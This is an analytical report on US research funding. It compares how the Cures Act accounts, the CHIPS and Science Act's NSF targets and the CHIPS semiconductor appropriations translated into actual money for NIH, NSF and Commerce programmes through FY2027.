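The cancer institute did better than BRAIN or All of Us, but the Moonshot's own projects did not necessarily benefit, because the institute had a budget of more than $7 billion and could spend the extra appropriations on any cancer research within its remit. An institute's budget can recover without the project recovering, as happened at the two institutes that receive BRAIN's Cures money. Both received larger ordinary appropriations in FY2024, but Congress directed $75 million at the National Institute of Mental Health to mental health research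 and $10 million at the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke to dementia, and BRAIN's base funding did not change.

### Whether Cures money added to NIH's budget

The next table shows the change from FY2023, the peak year, to FY2026, in millions of dollars. The All of Us figures are approximate.

| | Change in Cures money | Change in other money | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
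| BRAIN | −255 | +4 | −251 |
| All of Us | −388 | close to 0 | about −390 |
| National Cancer Institute | −216 | +254 | +38 |
| NIH as a whole | −859 | +669 | −190 |

NIH as a whole replaced 78 percent of the Cures Act funding it lost, but the two projects that had relied on that funding most, BRAIN and the All of Us cohort, replaced almost none of theirs. Cures Act money was never more than 2.3 percent of NIH's yearly funding, so the agency could absorb the loss. At the peak, though, that money supplied two-thirds of BRAIN's budget and more than three-quarters of the cohort's.

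The Cures Act account may not have enlarged NIH's budget, because appropriators could have offset each instalment by cutting NIH's ordinary funding. Subtracting the instalments from the Congressional Research Service's yearly totals gives a rough test of whether they did. The figures are in millions of dollars and exclude ARPA-H, a separate health research agency within NIH.

| Fiscal year | NIH total | Change in Cures money | All other money | Change in other money |
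|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32,311 | – | 32,311 | +2,000 |
| 2017 | 34,301 | +352 | 33,949 | +1,638 |
| 2018 | 37,311 | +144 | 36,815 | +2,866 |
| 2019 | 39,313 | +215 | 38,602 | +1,787 |
| 2020 | 41,690 | −219 | 41,198 | +2,596 |
| 2021 | 42,941 | −88 | 42,537 | +1,339 |
| 2022 | 45,183 | +92 | 44,687 | +2,150 |
| 2023 | 47,683 | +589 | 46,598 | +1,911 |
| 2024 | 47,311 | −678 | 46,904 | +306 |
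| 2025 | 47,035 | −280 | 46,908 | +4 |
| 2026 | 47,493 | +99 | 47,267 | +359 |

If appropriators had offset changes in the Cures Act instalments with changes in other funding, other funding should have grown slowly when an instalment jumped and quickly when one fell. FY2019 and FY2020 fit that pattern. FY2018 and FY2021 do not, because other funding grew fastest in FY2018, when the instalment rose, and rather slowly in FY2021, when it fell. The test is weak because other funding moved by a billion dollars or more between years for reasons unrelated to the Cures Act, so an offset of two or three hundred million would not be detectable.

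Cures money did not replace NIH's other funding wholesale. That funding rose every year from FY2016 to FY2023, by $14.3 billion in all, or about thirteen times the largest Cures instalment. The growth had already started in FY2016, before the Act passed, so Congress evidently wanted to spend more on NIH with or without the account. Congress might have increased the other funding slightly more if the account had not existed, but budget tables cannot show whether it would have.

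Most likely, Cures money enlarged NIH's budget while it lasted, but much of BRAIN's FY2023 instalment replaced base funding within NIH. NIH's other funding grew by $1.9 billion that year, so the money taken from BRAIN's base probably paid for other medical research rather than for schools or job training.

In FY2024, the instalment fell by $678 million just as spending caps returned, and other funding rose by only $306 million. Cures money had been easy to provide because it was exempt from the caps, but any replacement had to fit under a nondefence cap that ordinary spending already filled. After adjustment for the rising cost of biomedical research, NIH's FY2026 funding was 8.7 percent below its FY2023 level.

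### FY2027, the first year without the account

The account closed on 30 September 2026, and by early December Congress had not decided what would replace it. The government was running on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. Kovac reported the House's vote at the start of September in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. The Cures Act scheduled no transfer for FY2027, so the stopgap had no new instalment to release.

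The House is further along than the Senate on a full-year bill. O'Toole and Prest report in *AAMC, NIH Coalition Issue Statements on House FY27 HHS Spending Bill* that the House Appropriations Committee approved one on 9 June by 34 votes to 28, along party lines. It would give NIH $47.4 billion and ARPA-H $1.5 billion. According to a summary by the committee's Democratic minority, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, the combined amount is $100 million more than in FY2026, and the bill contains no direct funding from the Cures Act.

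That $100 million understates how much the House committee added to NIH's ordinary budget. The FY2026 figure in the comparison matches NIH's total only if it includes the final $226 million from the Cures account. The bill therefore replaces all of that money and adds $100 million, raising ordinary appropriations by about $326 million. By the Democrats' count, the same bill cuts the subcommittee's total by 9 percent and eliminates a $345 million agency that studies the quality of health care.

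The increases in the House bill would not necessarily benefit BRAIN. The neurological institute would gain $62 million in ordinary funding but lose the $97.5 million it received from the Cures account for BRAIN in FY2026. Even if it spent the whole increase on BRAIN, it would have about $35 million less for the initiative. The mental health institute also loses $97.5 million, and the Democrats' summary lists no increase for it. The National Cancer Institute, which had received no Cures money since FY2023, would get the largest increase, $110 million.

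The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November, 25 days before the stopgap was due to expire. Under that version too, any money for BRAIN and All of Us must come from ordinary funds. The House and Senate were still negotiating after the November elections, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as unsettled.

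Research groups have sought ordinary appropriations rather than a new account. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for BRAIN in a letter coordinated by the American Brain Coalition. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, requested the same amount in testimony to the House subcommittee and argued that the programme now needed discretionary appropriations to continue. The president of the Society for Neuroscience also requested that amount from the subcommittee. Spitzer's *In Support of FY 2027 Appropriations for the National Institutes of Health* also asked for $4.1 billion more for NIH as a whole. The All of Us coalition wants a dedicated sum as close as possible to the study's FY2023 budget, more than $400 million above what the administration proposed.

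The BRAIN request for FY2027 is $468 million, only $39 million more than the programme's FY2026 budget of $429 million, but appropriators would have to double BRAIN's base funding to meet it. The $195 million that came from the Cures account in FY2026 did not count against their allocation, whereas all of the $468 million would count in FY2027. On the more likely reading of the FY2022 figures, doubling the base would only return it to its level before the largest Cures instalment arrived. If appropriators instead hold the base at its FY2026 level, BRAIN will have $234 million, 45 percent less than the year before.

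## The CHIPS and Science Act's targets for the National Science Foundation, and what was appropriated

Now that the Cures account is closed, BRAIN's supporters must get its whole budget from one subcommittee's allocation. NSF's supporters have had the same problem with everything Congress promised the agency in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The Act provided money immediately for the semiconductor industry, but section 10303, which set NSF's yearly budget targets, only authorized appropriations.

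Section 10303 sets a funding target for each of NSF's six accounts in each of five years. Together, the targets rise from $11.9 billion for FY2023 to $18.9 billion for FY2027, more than twice the $8.8 billion NSF had in FY2022. The table groups the amounts that NSF lists in its budget documents, in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: technology directorate | 1,500 | 3,350 | 3,550 | 3,800 | 4,100 | 16,300 |
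| Research: everything else | 7,550 | 8,700 | 9,300 | 10,000 | 10,600 | 46,150 |
| Education | 1,950 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 2,850 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Large facilities | 249 | 355 | 370 | 372 | 375 | 1,721 |
| Administration and oversight | 648 | 742 | 787 | 810 | 844 | 3,832 |
| Total | 11,897 | 15,647 | 16,707 | 17,832 | 18,919 | 81,003 |

The technology directorate, formally the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), funds work that brings research closer to practical use, including grants to small businesses and regional partnerships. Its target more than doubled in the second year, accounting for half of that year's rise in NSF's total target. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* describes TIP's targets as by far the most ambitious in the Act.

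Published totals for TIP differ. The directorate's own budget lines add up to $16.3 billion, but *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an opinion piece by a long-time advocate for NSF, gives $20 billion. The larger figure probably includes $4 billion for fellowships in key technology fields, which the Act placed in the education account.

NSF could have used at least some of the new money quickly. In FY2020, a lack of funds led it to turn down more than 4,000 proposals rated "Very Good" or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Funding them would have cost $3.9 billion, somewhat more than the increase Congress authorized for FY2023.

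### Targets, requests and appropriations

Congress never appropriated the authorized amount, and no President requested it. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The FY2026 appropriation comes from the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and all other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | President's request | Appropriated | Share of authorized sum |
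|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,897 | 10,492 | 9,877 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15,647 | 11,315 | 9,060 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16,707 | 10,183 | 9,060 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17,832 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 49% |
| Total | 62,083 | 35,893 | 36,747 | 59% |

The FY2023 figure combines a regular appropriation of $8,837 million with about $1,040 million in one-time supplemental funding. The FY2025 figure includes the $234 million in emergency funding for large facilities that NSF could not spend.

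The NSF's appropriation fell by $310 million in FY2026, but the main research account stayed at $7,176.5 million. Congress cut education by $234 million and administration by $93 million, and added $17 million for large facilities. Education was furthest from its target, with $938 million of the $2,850 million authorized.

### Two measures of the shortfall

Over the four completed years, Congress appropriated $36.747 billion for the National Science Foundation, 59 percent of the $62.083 billion it had authorized.

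Most of that 59 percent is money NSF would have received without any budget increase. If Congress had ignored section 10303 and repeated NSF's FY2022 budget of $8,838 million for four years, NSF would have received $35,352 million, or 57 percent of the authorized total. Actual appropriations were only two percentage points higher, so Congress delivered little of the growth it had authorized.

A better measure counts only the growth over NSF's budget before the Act. The next table, in millions of dollars, subtracts that budget ($8,838 million) from each year's authorization and appropriation.

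| Fiscal year | Promised increase | Delivered increase | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,059 | 1,039 | 34% |
| 2024 | 6,809 | 222 | 3% |
| 2025 | 7,869 | 222 | 3% |
| 2026 | 8,994 | −88 | −1% |
| Total | 26,731 | 1,395 | 5% |

Congress appropriated $1.395 billion of the $26.731 billion increase that the Act authorized for NSF, or 5 percent. The share falls to 4 percent without the $234 million that NSF could not spend. Three-quarters of the $1.395 billion came in the first year, and by FY2026 NSF had less money than before the Act.

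The 5 percent figure overstates what Congress provided because it isn't adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service converts NSF's budgets into FY2023 dollars. If its price index is also applied to FY2026, the four appropriations total about $35.5 billion. Four budgets with the buying power of FY2022's would have totaled $37.0 billion, so NSF lost about $1.5 billion in real terms.

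The 5 percent also cannot be credited to the Act. From FY2017 to FY2022, when NSF had no authorized totals, its appropriation grew by an average of $273 million a year. If that pace had continued, NSF would have received $38.1 billion over the four years, about $1.3 billion more than it received with the Act's targets in force.

### Why Congress did not provide the money

In August 2022, Congress set a target of $11.9 billion for NSF in FY2023 through the CHIPS and Science Act. That December, the same Congress appropriated $9.9 billion, $2.0 billion less. Later spending caps and a later President made things harder for NSF, but they cannot explain this first shortfall, because no cap applied that year and President Biden, who had signed the Act, was still in office.

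Unlike the Cures Act, the CHIPS and Science Act included no offsets for its NSF targets and did not exempt the money from allocations or spending caps. Every extra dollar for NSF therefore had to come from the allocation it shares with NASA and the departments of Justice and Commerce.

The Senate's FY2027 bill shows how hard it would be to meet NSF's target of $18.9 billion. The bill divides $81.1 billion, including $8.8 billion for NSF, $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the Federal Bureau of Investigation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Finding another $10.1 billion for NSF within that total would require cuts about as large as cancelling both NASA's Artemis Moon programme ($8.3 billion) and the whole budget of the Census Bureau ($1.9 billion). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice,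 Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the ten-yearly census is a constitutional obligation and gives the bureau substantial extra money to prepare for 2030.

Offsetting the cost of NSF's targets, as the Cures Act did for its three accounts, would have been difficult. Those accounts required $6.3 billion of savings over ten years. NSF's targets exceeded the FY2022 level by a total of $36.8 billion over five years, nearly six times as much. Congress may have left out offsets because it could not agree on any that large.

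The Federation of American Scientists found that FY2023 appropriations were 17 percent below the Act's target for NSF and 9 percent below it for the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is funded through the same appropriations subcommittee as NSF, received $103 million more than its target, but only because members of Congress had added $395 million for projects they chose, mostly construction. Without those projects, NIST would have been 19 percent short.

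#### One-time money and the 2023 caps

NSF's regular appropriation for FY2023 was $1 million lower than the year before. The entire increase in its funding that year came from supplemental appropriations, so keeping total funding level in FY2024 required adding about $1 billion to the regular appropriation.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act, which Congress passed in June 2023 to settle a dispute over the federal debt limit, capped nondefence discretionary spending at $703.7 billion in FY2024 and $710.7 billion in FY2025. NSF's regular appropriation rose by $223 million in FY2024, but its total fell by 8 percent because Congress did not replace the previous year's supplemental money.

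Congress could not realistically have met the FY2025 target under these limits. Reaching it from NSF's FY2024 budget would have required an increase of $7.6 billion, but the cap for all nondefence agencies rose by only $7.0 billion. The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 kept NSF at $9.06 billion while its target rose by another $1.06 billion.

The lost supplemental money and the caps account for only a modest part of the shortfall. If Congress had held NSF at its FY2023 total of $9,877 million for the next three years, the agency would have received about $2.8 billion more, about a ninth of the $25.3 billion gap between authorizations and appropriations over the four years. Holding the FY2023 level would have delivered 16 percent of the promised increase.

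#### The change of administration

Presidential requests were below the targets from the start. President Biden asked for 88 percent of the authorized sum for FY2023, 72 percent for FY2024 and 61 percent for FY2025. President Trump asked for 22 percent for FY2026, which would have cut NSF's budget by more than half.

Congress gave NSF more than twice what Trump had requested. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reported that both parties had negotiated the spending package, which passed the House on 8 January and the Senate a week later. NSF's appropriation fell by $310 million that year, a small cut compared with the $9.1 billion by which it already fell short of its target. The request probably affected the debate more than the appropriation, because NSF's supporters had to spend the year protecting a budget of about $9 billion and had little opportunity to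 argue for $17.8 billion.

### FY2027, the last year of the targets

Congress had authorized $18.9 billion for FY2027, and the President requested $3.96 billion, 79 percent less. According to the House Science Committee, NSF estimates that it could fund 7 percent of competitive proposals under the request, down from 18 percent. The administration also requested $900 million in new mandatory funding, outside the subcommittee's allocation, to build an Antarctic research ship.

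The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a bill giving NSF $7.0 billion, a cut of $1.75 billion, the University of Washington reported. The subcommittee's total allocation fell by $670 million, according to *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*, a summary by the mechanical engineers' society ASME. The smaller allocation therefore explains only part of NSF's cut, and the other $1.08 billion went to the rest of the bill.

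Senate appropriators published their draft on 12 November, with a modest increase for NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Stand Up for Science Foundation puts the Senate figure at about $8.83 billion. For FY2026, the House committee had also proposed $7.0 billion and the Senate committee $9.0 billion, and the final $8.75 billion was much closer to the Senate's number.

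The next table shows how each possible outcome would affect the two measures over the full five years. "Stopgap level" is the outcome if Congress extends the FY2026 amount for the whole year.

| FY2027 outcome | NSF funding ($ million) | Share of authorized total | Share of promised increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | about 8,830 | 56% | 3.8% |
| Stopgap level | 8,750 | 56% | 3.6% |
| House committee | 7,000 | 54% | −1.2% |
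| President's request | 3,963 | 50% | −9.5% |

Under the House bill, NSF would receive less in total over the five years covered by section 10303 than if Congress had frozen its budget at the FY2022 level.

As of 4 December, a week before the stopgap was due to expire, Congress had not agreed on a figure. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate majority leader had taken a procedural step towards combining another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill and other measures. A day later, Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Quote of the Day*, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee rejected that plan and warned that extra items could cause the talks to fail.

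### The authorizations of 2002, 2007 and 2010

In the two decades before the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress set rising funding targets for NSF three times. The National Science Foundation Authorization Act of 2002 covered FY2003 to FY2007, the America COMPETES Act of 2007 covered FY2008 to FY2010, and a 2010 law renewing it covered FY2011 to FY2013. All three, like the 2022 Act, grew out of worries that the United States was losing its lead in technology.

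The table shows both measures for all four laws, in millions of dollars, using the Congressional Research Service's figures. Each starting point is NSF's appropriation in the year before the law's first target. The last column adds two large one-time sums from Congress, $3,002 million in stimulus money in FY2009 and the supplemental money in FY2023.

| Law | Years | Authorized | Regular appropriations | Share of total | Share of promised increase | Same, with one-time money |
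|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2003–07 | 37,664 | 27,873 | 74% | 28% | 28% |
| 2007 | 2008–10 | 22,058 | 19,492 | 88% | 42% | 110% |
| 2010 | 2011–13 | 23,524 | 20,723 | 88% | 4% | 4% |
| 2022 | 2023–26 | 62,083 | 35,707 | 58% | 1% | 5% |

Congress delivered more than a quarter of the promised growth after the 2002 law, about two-fifths after the 2007 law, and almost none after the 2010 and 2022 laws. It appropriated 88 percent of the total authorized under each of the two COMPETES laws, so that measure does not show the difference between them.

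NSF received more than its target in only one of these 15 years, FY2009, when stimulus money raised its funding to $9,496 million against a target of $7,326 million. Congress passed the stimulus to fight a recession, not to meet the COMPETES Act's targets, and NSF's regular budget the next year was $6,873 million.

The two weakest results both came in periods with spending caps, which began in FY2012 and FY2024. But NSF's regular appropriation had already fallen in FY2011 and FY2023, before each set of caps took effect, so caps can't be the whole cause. NSF's appropriation rose by 28 percent between FY2013 and FY2022, when there were no authorized totals to meet.

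Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calls this history an "authorization trap" and writes that Congress has authorized a doubling of NSF's budget four times in twenty years. That overstates the targets, because only the 2002 and 2022 laws set a final figure at least twice NSF's budget at the time. The COMPETES targets ended 38 and 21 percent above where they began. But Widder is right about the outcome, since NSF's FY2026 appropriation is within 1 percent of its FY2006 appropriation after inflation.

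### What authorizations can do without money

An authorization may still be useful if it leads Presidents to request more money, gives advocates a figure to cite, or creates lasting programmes, and Section 10303 did each of these to a small extent.

The Act affected the President's budget requests only briefly. Biden's FY2023 request came before the Act, so the FY2024 request was the first it could influence. That year he asked for $11.3 billion for NSF. TIP would have received the largest increase of any directorate, but its total of $1.2 billion was still $2.2 billion below target. After Congress imposed the caps, the FY2025 request was $1.1 billion lower, even though the target had risen by about the same amount. Since then the targets seem to have had no influence on the White House. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still lists a "CHIPS and Science Spend Plan" on its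 contents page, but it requests only about a fifth of the authorized sum.

The authorized figure has been more useful as a benchmark to NSF's supporters than to the people who set its budget. The Federation of American Scientists used it to show shortfalls programme by programme, and in July 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee compared the President's request with it. Appropriators mostly use earlier funding levels instead. For FY2026, the House appropriations committee told NSF to give several programmes at least their FY2025 funding, and its Senate counterpart used FY2024 levels in the same way, according to the Congressional Research Service. Using earlier budgets as a benchmark protects NSF from cuts but doesn't move its funding towards the authorized target, which is twice as high.

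#### The technology directorate as a test

The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) is the best example in favour of authorizations, because the Act gave it a legal charter and its own funding targets. But NSF had already set up the directorate in March 2022, five months before the Act, largely by moving existing programmes into it. Those programmes were worth $369 million in FY2021, according to Widder.

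NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) received about $880 million in FY2023 (59 percent of its target), $618 million in FY2024 (18 percent) and $901 million in FY2026 (24 percent). The increase in TIP's annual funding from FY2021 to FY2026 was 16 percent of the increase the Act authorized, compared with 3 percent for NSF as a whole.

Much of this was NSF's own choice. Congress normally appropriates one sum for research and lets NSF divide it among the directorates. In FY2023 NSF put about half of its extra money into TIP. Appropriators did single out at least one of the programmes the Act had authorized for TIP. In their FY2026 reports, the House committee set aside $205 million and the Senate committee up to $200 million for Regional Innovation Engines, which are regional research partnerships.

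Part of TIP's growth came from cuts to NSF's other research directorates. NSF's research account was the same size in FY2026 as in FY2024, but TIP's share of it grew by $283 million while the six older directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Social science lost 40 percent and biology 27 percent. TIP's gain equals about a third of the older directorates' losses, and most of the rest went to administration, polar research and programmes that span several fields. Widder is therefore only partly right to conclude that TIP, which Congress had presented as an addition to NSF, took money from everything else.

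The Act's role in the shift is also uncertain. The authorization was in force in FY2024 too, when TIP's budget fell by 30 percent. In the final FY2026 agreement, Congress told NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level, but all six older directorates fell further than that. NSF's leaders evidently wanted to favour TIP, and the Act at most gave them a reason.

The charter may matter more when budgets shrink. The President's FY2027 request would cut TIP by 43 percent but close the social science directorate, which has no charter in law, as Widder points out. However, the administration also wants NSF to concentrate on artificial intelligence and quantum research, which are among the fields the Act assigns to TIP, so it might have kept TIP open even without a charter. The Senate's draft rejects closing the social science directorate, while the House bill does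 not mention the closure, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

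## The money the CHIPS and Science Act provided at once

Division A of the CHIPS and Science Act, the CHIPS Act of 2022, appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, spread over six fiscal years. Division B set funding targets for NSF but did not appropriate the money to meet them. Both divisions passed in the same votes, 64 to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House, according to Harvard University's *Federal Update*.

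### Four funds in the Treasury

Section 102 of *Public Law 117–167* (2022) created four funds in the Treasury. For each fund, Congress wrote "there is appropriated" and a sum for each year, so no later Congress had to vote on the money. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. The first two columns show money from one fund, run by the Commerce Department.

| Fiscal year | Manufacturing incentives | Commerce research | NSF workforce fund | Defence fund | International fund | Total |
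|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19,000 | 5,000 | – | – | – | 24,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 400 | 100 | 7,525 |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 25 | 400 | 100 | 6,825 |
| 2025 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 6,650 |
| 2026 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 7,150 |
| 2027 | – | – | 50 | 400 | 100 | 550 |
| Total | 39,000 | 11,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 500 | 52,700 |

The incentives help companies build or expand chip factories in the United States. The research money pays for a national semiconductor technology centre, a chip-packaging programme, research on measurement, and up to three manufacturing institutes. NSF's fund trains people to work in the industry.

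The $24 billion for FY2022 became available when President Biden signed the Act in August 2022. The other $28.7 billion was appropriated in advance for later fiscal years. Commerce and NSF have no deadline for spending their money, but each year's $400 million for defence lapses when the fiscal year ends.

Money in an appropriation law normally counts as discretionary spending. Congress exempted section 102 from that rule, so the chip money did not count toward spending caps or the appropriations committees' allocation. Congress also kept the cost off the pay-as-you-go scorecards and exempted the four funds from automatic cuts. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) therefore lists the chip money as mandatory spending. When caps returned in FY2024, that year's $6.8 billion in chip money did not reduce the amount available for other programmes under the caps.

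Section 102, as enacted, does not designate the chip money as emergency spending, so the money did not need the President's agreement, unlike NSF's emergency construction money for FY2025. The only emergency designation in CBO's estimate covers $19 million for Supreme Court security, in a separate division of the Act. Some descriptions call the chip money emergency spending, including a Senate Commerce Committee summary that refers to "emergency supplemental appropriations". The Senate's 2021 bill would have provided emergency money (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

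The Act included no spending cuts or new revenue to offset its cost. In *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put that cost at $79.3 billion over ten years, including a tax credit for chip factories, and urged Congress to pay for it. The figure excludes about $200 billion, mostly for research, that the Act authorized but did not appropriate.

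A budget deadlock can still delay the chip money in one way. Each year the appropriations committees may propose their own division of the money among programmes. The President can divide it only if Congress enacts the relevant full-year appropriations bill without having done so. On a plain reading, NSF's last $50 million was still undivided in early December 2026, because Congress had passed only a stopgap for FY2027. Delay does little harm to NSF's fund, but the defence fund's last $400 million expires on 30 September 2027.

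### How much of each half arrived

Of the $52.7 billion, $52.15 billion was scheduled to become available by the end of FY2026, and there is no sign that Congress cancelled any of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists two laws amending the CHIPS Act since 2022. One exempted some projects from environmental review, and the other raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent. Over the same years, NSF received 5 percent of the increase that Division B authorized for it.

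The workforce fund is the closest comparison because NSF is the agency in both cases. NSF's spending plan, *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors and Science Act (CHIPS) FY 2026*, includes the full $50 million scheduled for that year, even though Congress cut the agency's ordinary appropriation. In 2022, an NSF official could have relied on the 2026 figure to plan a training programme for chip technicians, but could not have relied on the promised increases to plan an expansion of physics grants. However, the fund totals only $200 million, compared with $36.8 billion of promised growth, so a Congress looking for savings had little reason to cut it.

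Congress first authorized the chip manufacturing incentives in the defence policy law for FY2021 but did not provide the $39 billion for them until August 2022. An authorization without funding was no more useful to chip makers than to scientists, and some chip makers said so. GlobalFoundries, which had committed to a second plant in New York in 2021, was reportedly waiting for the CHIPS Act to pass before it submitted construction plans.

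In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that it should get rid of the CHIPS Act and use whatever money was left to reduce debt. That would have required a new law, and Congress did not pass one. Four months later, it made the tax credit more generous. The advance appropriation has therefore remained in place despite the President's opposition, though opposition from Congress would be a harder test and has not yet occurred.

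### What else differed between the halves

The form of the funding does not fully explain the outcome, because Congress chose the stronger form for the programme it wanted more. It had reasons to want chip factories that did not apply to NSF's grants.

National security was one reason Congress funded chip manufacturing at once. The United States' share of the world's chip-making capacity had fallen from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. The pandemic then interrupted chip supplies, while supporters of physics grants could not point to a comparable shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) describes reliance on East Asian factories as a continuing worry for many members of Congress.

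The industry could also tie the money to particular plants in specific states. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, pressed Congress in 2021 to fund the programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies by June 2021, when the Senate passed its earlier bill. A member of Congress who voted against the money risked stopping hiring that was already under way.

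Factory subsidies and research budgets also differ in how long they must last. A subsidy to build a factory can end when the factory opens, and Congress made FY2026 the last year of the incentives. A larger NSF needs its larger budget every year, so five years of advance funding would only have delayed its competition with other agencies for money until FY2028.

Congress provided the chip money without offsets, even though it exceeded all of NSF's promised growth by about $16 billion, so size does not explain the difference. Congress could have written a smaller version of section 102 for NSF, as it did for the workforce fund, covering perhaps the first two years of growth. Too few members were willing to add that cost to the deficit in 2022.

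### Money available but not yet paid

The Commerce Department pays manufacturing awards as companies reach agreed milestones, the last of which falls in 2033. CBO expected the government to pay out only $24.5 billion of the $52.7 billion by the end of FY2026.

By January 2025, Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, to 19 companies. Twelve other companies had preliminary agreements worth up to $1.6 billion, and as of June 2026 public records showed no final award to any of them. A shortage of money probably isn't the reason, because roughly $4 billion remains after subtracting the awards, the defence project described below and the Act's 2 percent allowance for administration. That figure doesn't account for the cost of the loans or any newer awards.

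Congress had thus secured the total, while most of the payments still lay ahead. Three decisions changed what the money would do.

### Secure Enclave, the defence chip project

Congress made the first of these changes in 2024, when it directed part of the manufacturing money to Secure Enclave, a programme to give the armed forces a protected supply of advanced chips. The Defense Department oversees the programme, and the award went to Intel, the US chip maker. The department announced $3 billion, but Intel later put the figure at $3.2 billion, or about 8 percent of the $39 billion for incentives.

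The Act's defence fund was poorly suited to such a project. It totalled $2 billion, provided in yearly instalments that expired, and Congress had barred the Defense Department from using it to construct facilities. The incentive money was larger and did not expire.

Section 102 had allowed for changes of this kind. Congress may enact an "alternate allocation" of each year's money by account, programme and project. If it assigns less than the full amount, the President must allocate the rest. If Congress had assigned only $4 billion of the $5 billion in incentives for FY2024, for example, the remaining $1 billion would not have returned to the Treasury. The clause therefore protects the total but lets appropriators change how it is divided every year.

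Money moved to Secure Enclave was as unavailable to a company seeking an ordinary factory grant as money Congress had cancelled. But this change went through Congress, whose members could debate and vote on it. The Commerce Department made the next two changes on its own.

### Natcast and the semiconductor research money

The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to establish the national semiconductor technology centre and operate it as a consortium with private companies, the Energy Department and NSF, but it did not name an operator. In 2023 the Commerce Department chose a committee, which selected a board. The board then incorporated a nonprofit, soon known as Natcast, to run the centre.

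On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of President, the Department of Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast. It announced up to $6.3 billion for the centre, on top of $1.1 billion already awarded for chip packaging. Together, these sums made up two-thirds of the Act's $11 billion for research. The agreement left out the usual clause that lets the government end a contract at its convenience, and it required yearly payments and milestone payments. A former advisory committee member said that part of the idea was to keep the research away from "the vagaries of annual government funding" (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

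The agreement with Natcast lasted seven months. On 25 August 2025 the new Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, shut Natcast out with two weeks' notice, according to Daniel Goetzel in a piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School. The Department of Commerce declared the agreement void and gave control of the centre to NIST, its measurement and standards agency.

The legal argument rests on a 1945 law that bars an agency from establishing a corporation to act as an agency unless another law specifically authorizes it. The Justice Department explained the reasoning a week later in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). The CHIPS Act calls for a consortium but does not mention a corporation to run the centre. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress told the Energy Secretary to create a nonprofit foundation, which suggests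 that it knew how to authorize one and chose not to here. The argument also depends on Commerce, not the private board, having established Natcast. The opinion's main evidence for this is a guidebook that Commerce gave the board, which included a certificate of incorporation, bylaws and a tax application ready to file.

The opinion's textual argument about the foundation is strong. Who created Natcast is less clear, since private trustees signed the papers and Zhang reports that the Justice Department had informally told the previous administration that the plan complied. The opinion is also the executive branch's advice to itself rather than a court ruling, and it was written for a client that wanted to leave the disputed agreement.

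Natcast's loss did not reduce the research appropriation. Deputy Secretary Paul Dabbar promised to use all of the money, and NIST opened a single call, running until September 2029, for proposals of at least $10 million each. But the kind of work it funded changed. Commerce cancelled funding for three shared research facilities, including one in Albany, New York, that was to receive up to $825 million for work with the most advanced chip-printing machines. NIST staff described the new method as closer to venture capital and urged applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return.

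By late 2026 the money was going to individual companies:

- In July, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million in research funding, in exchange for minority shareholdings, as Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reported.
- In October it announced up to $389 million for four firms working on power chips and materials. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) calls these final awards, but Semiconductor Today's *Vertical Semiconductor gains $73m in US CHIPS Act funding* describes an award announced the same week as a letter of intent, so some of the money may not yet be firm.
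- On 24 November it signed a final award of up to $38 million to Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

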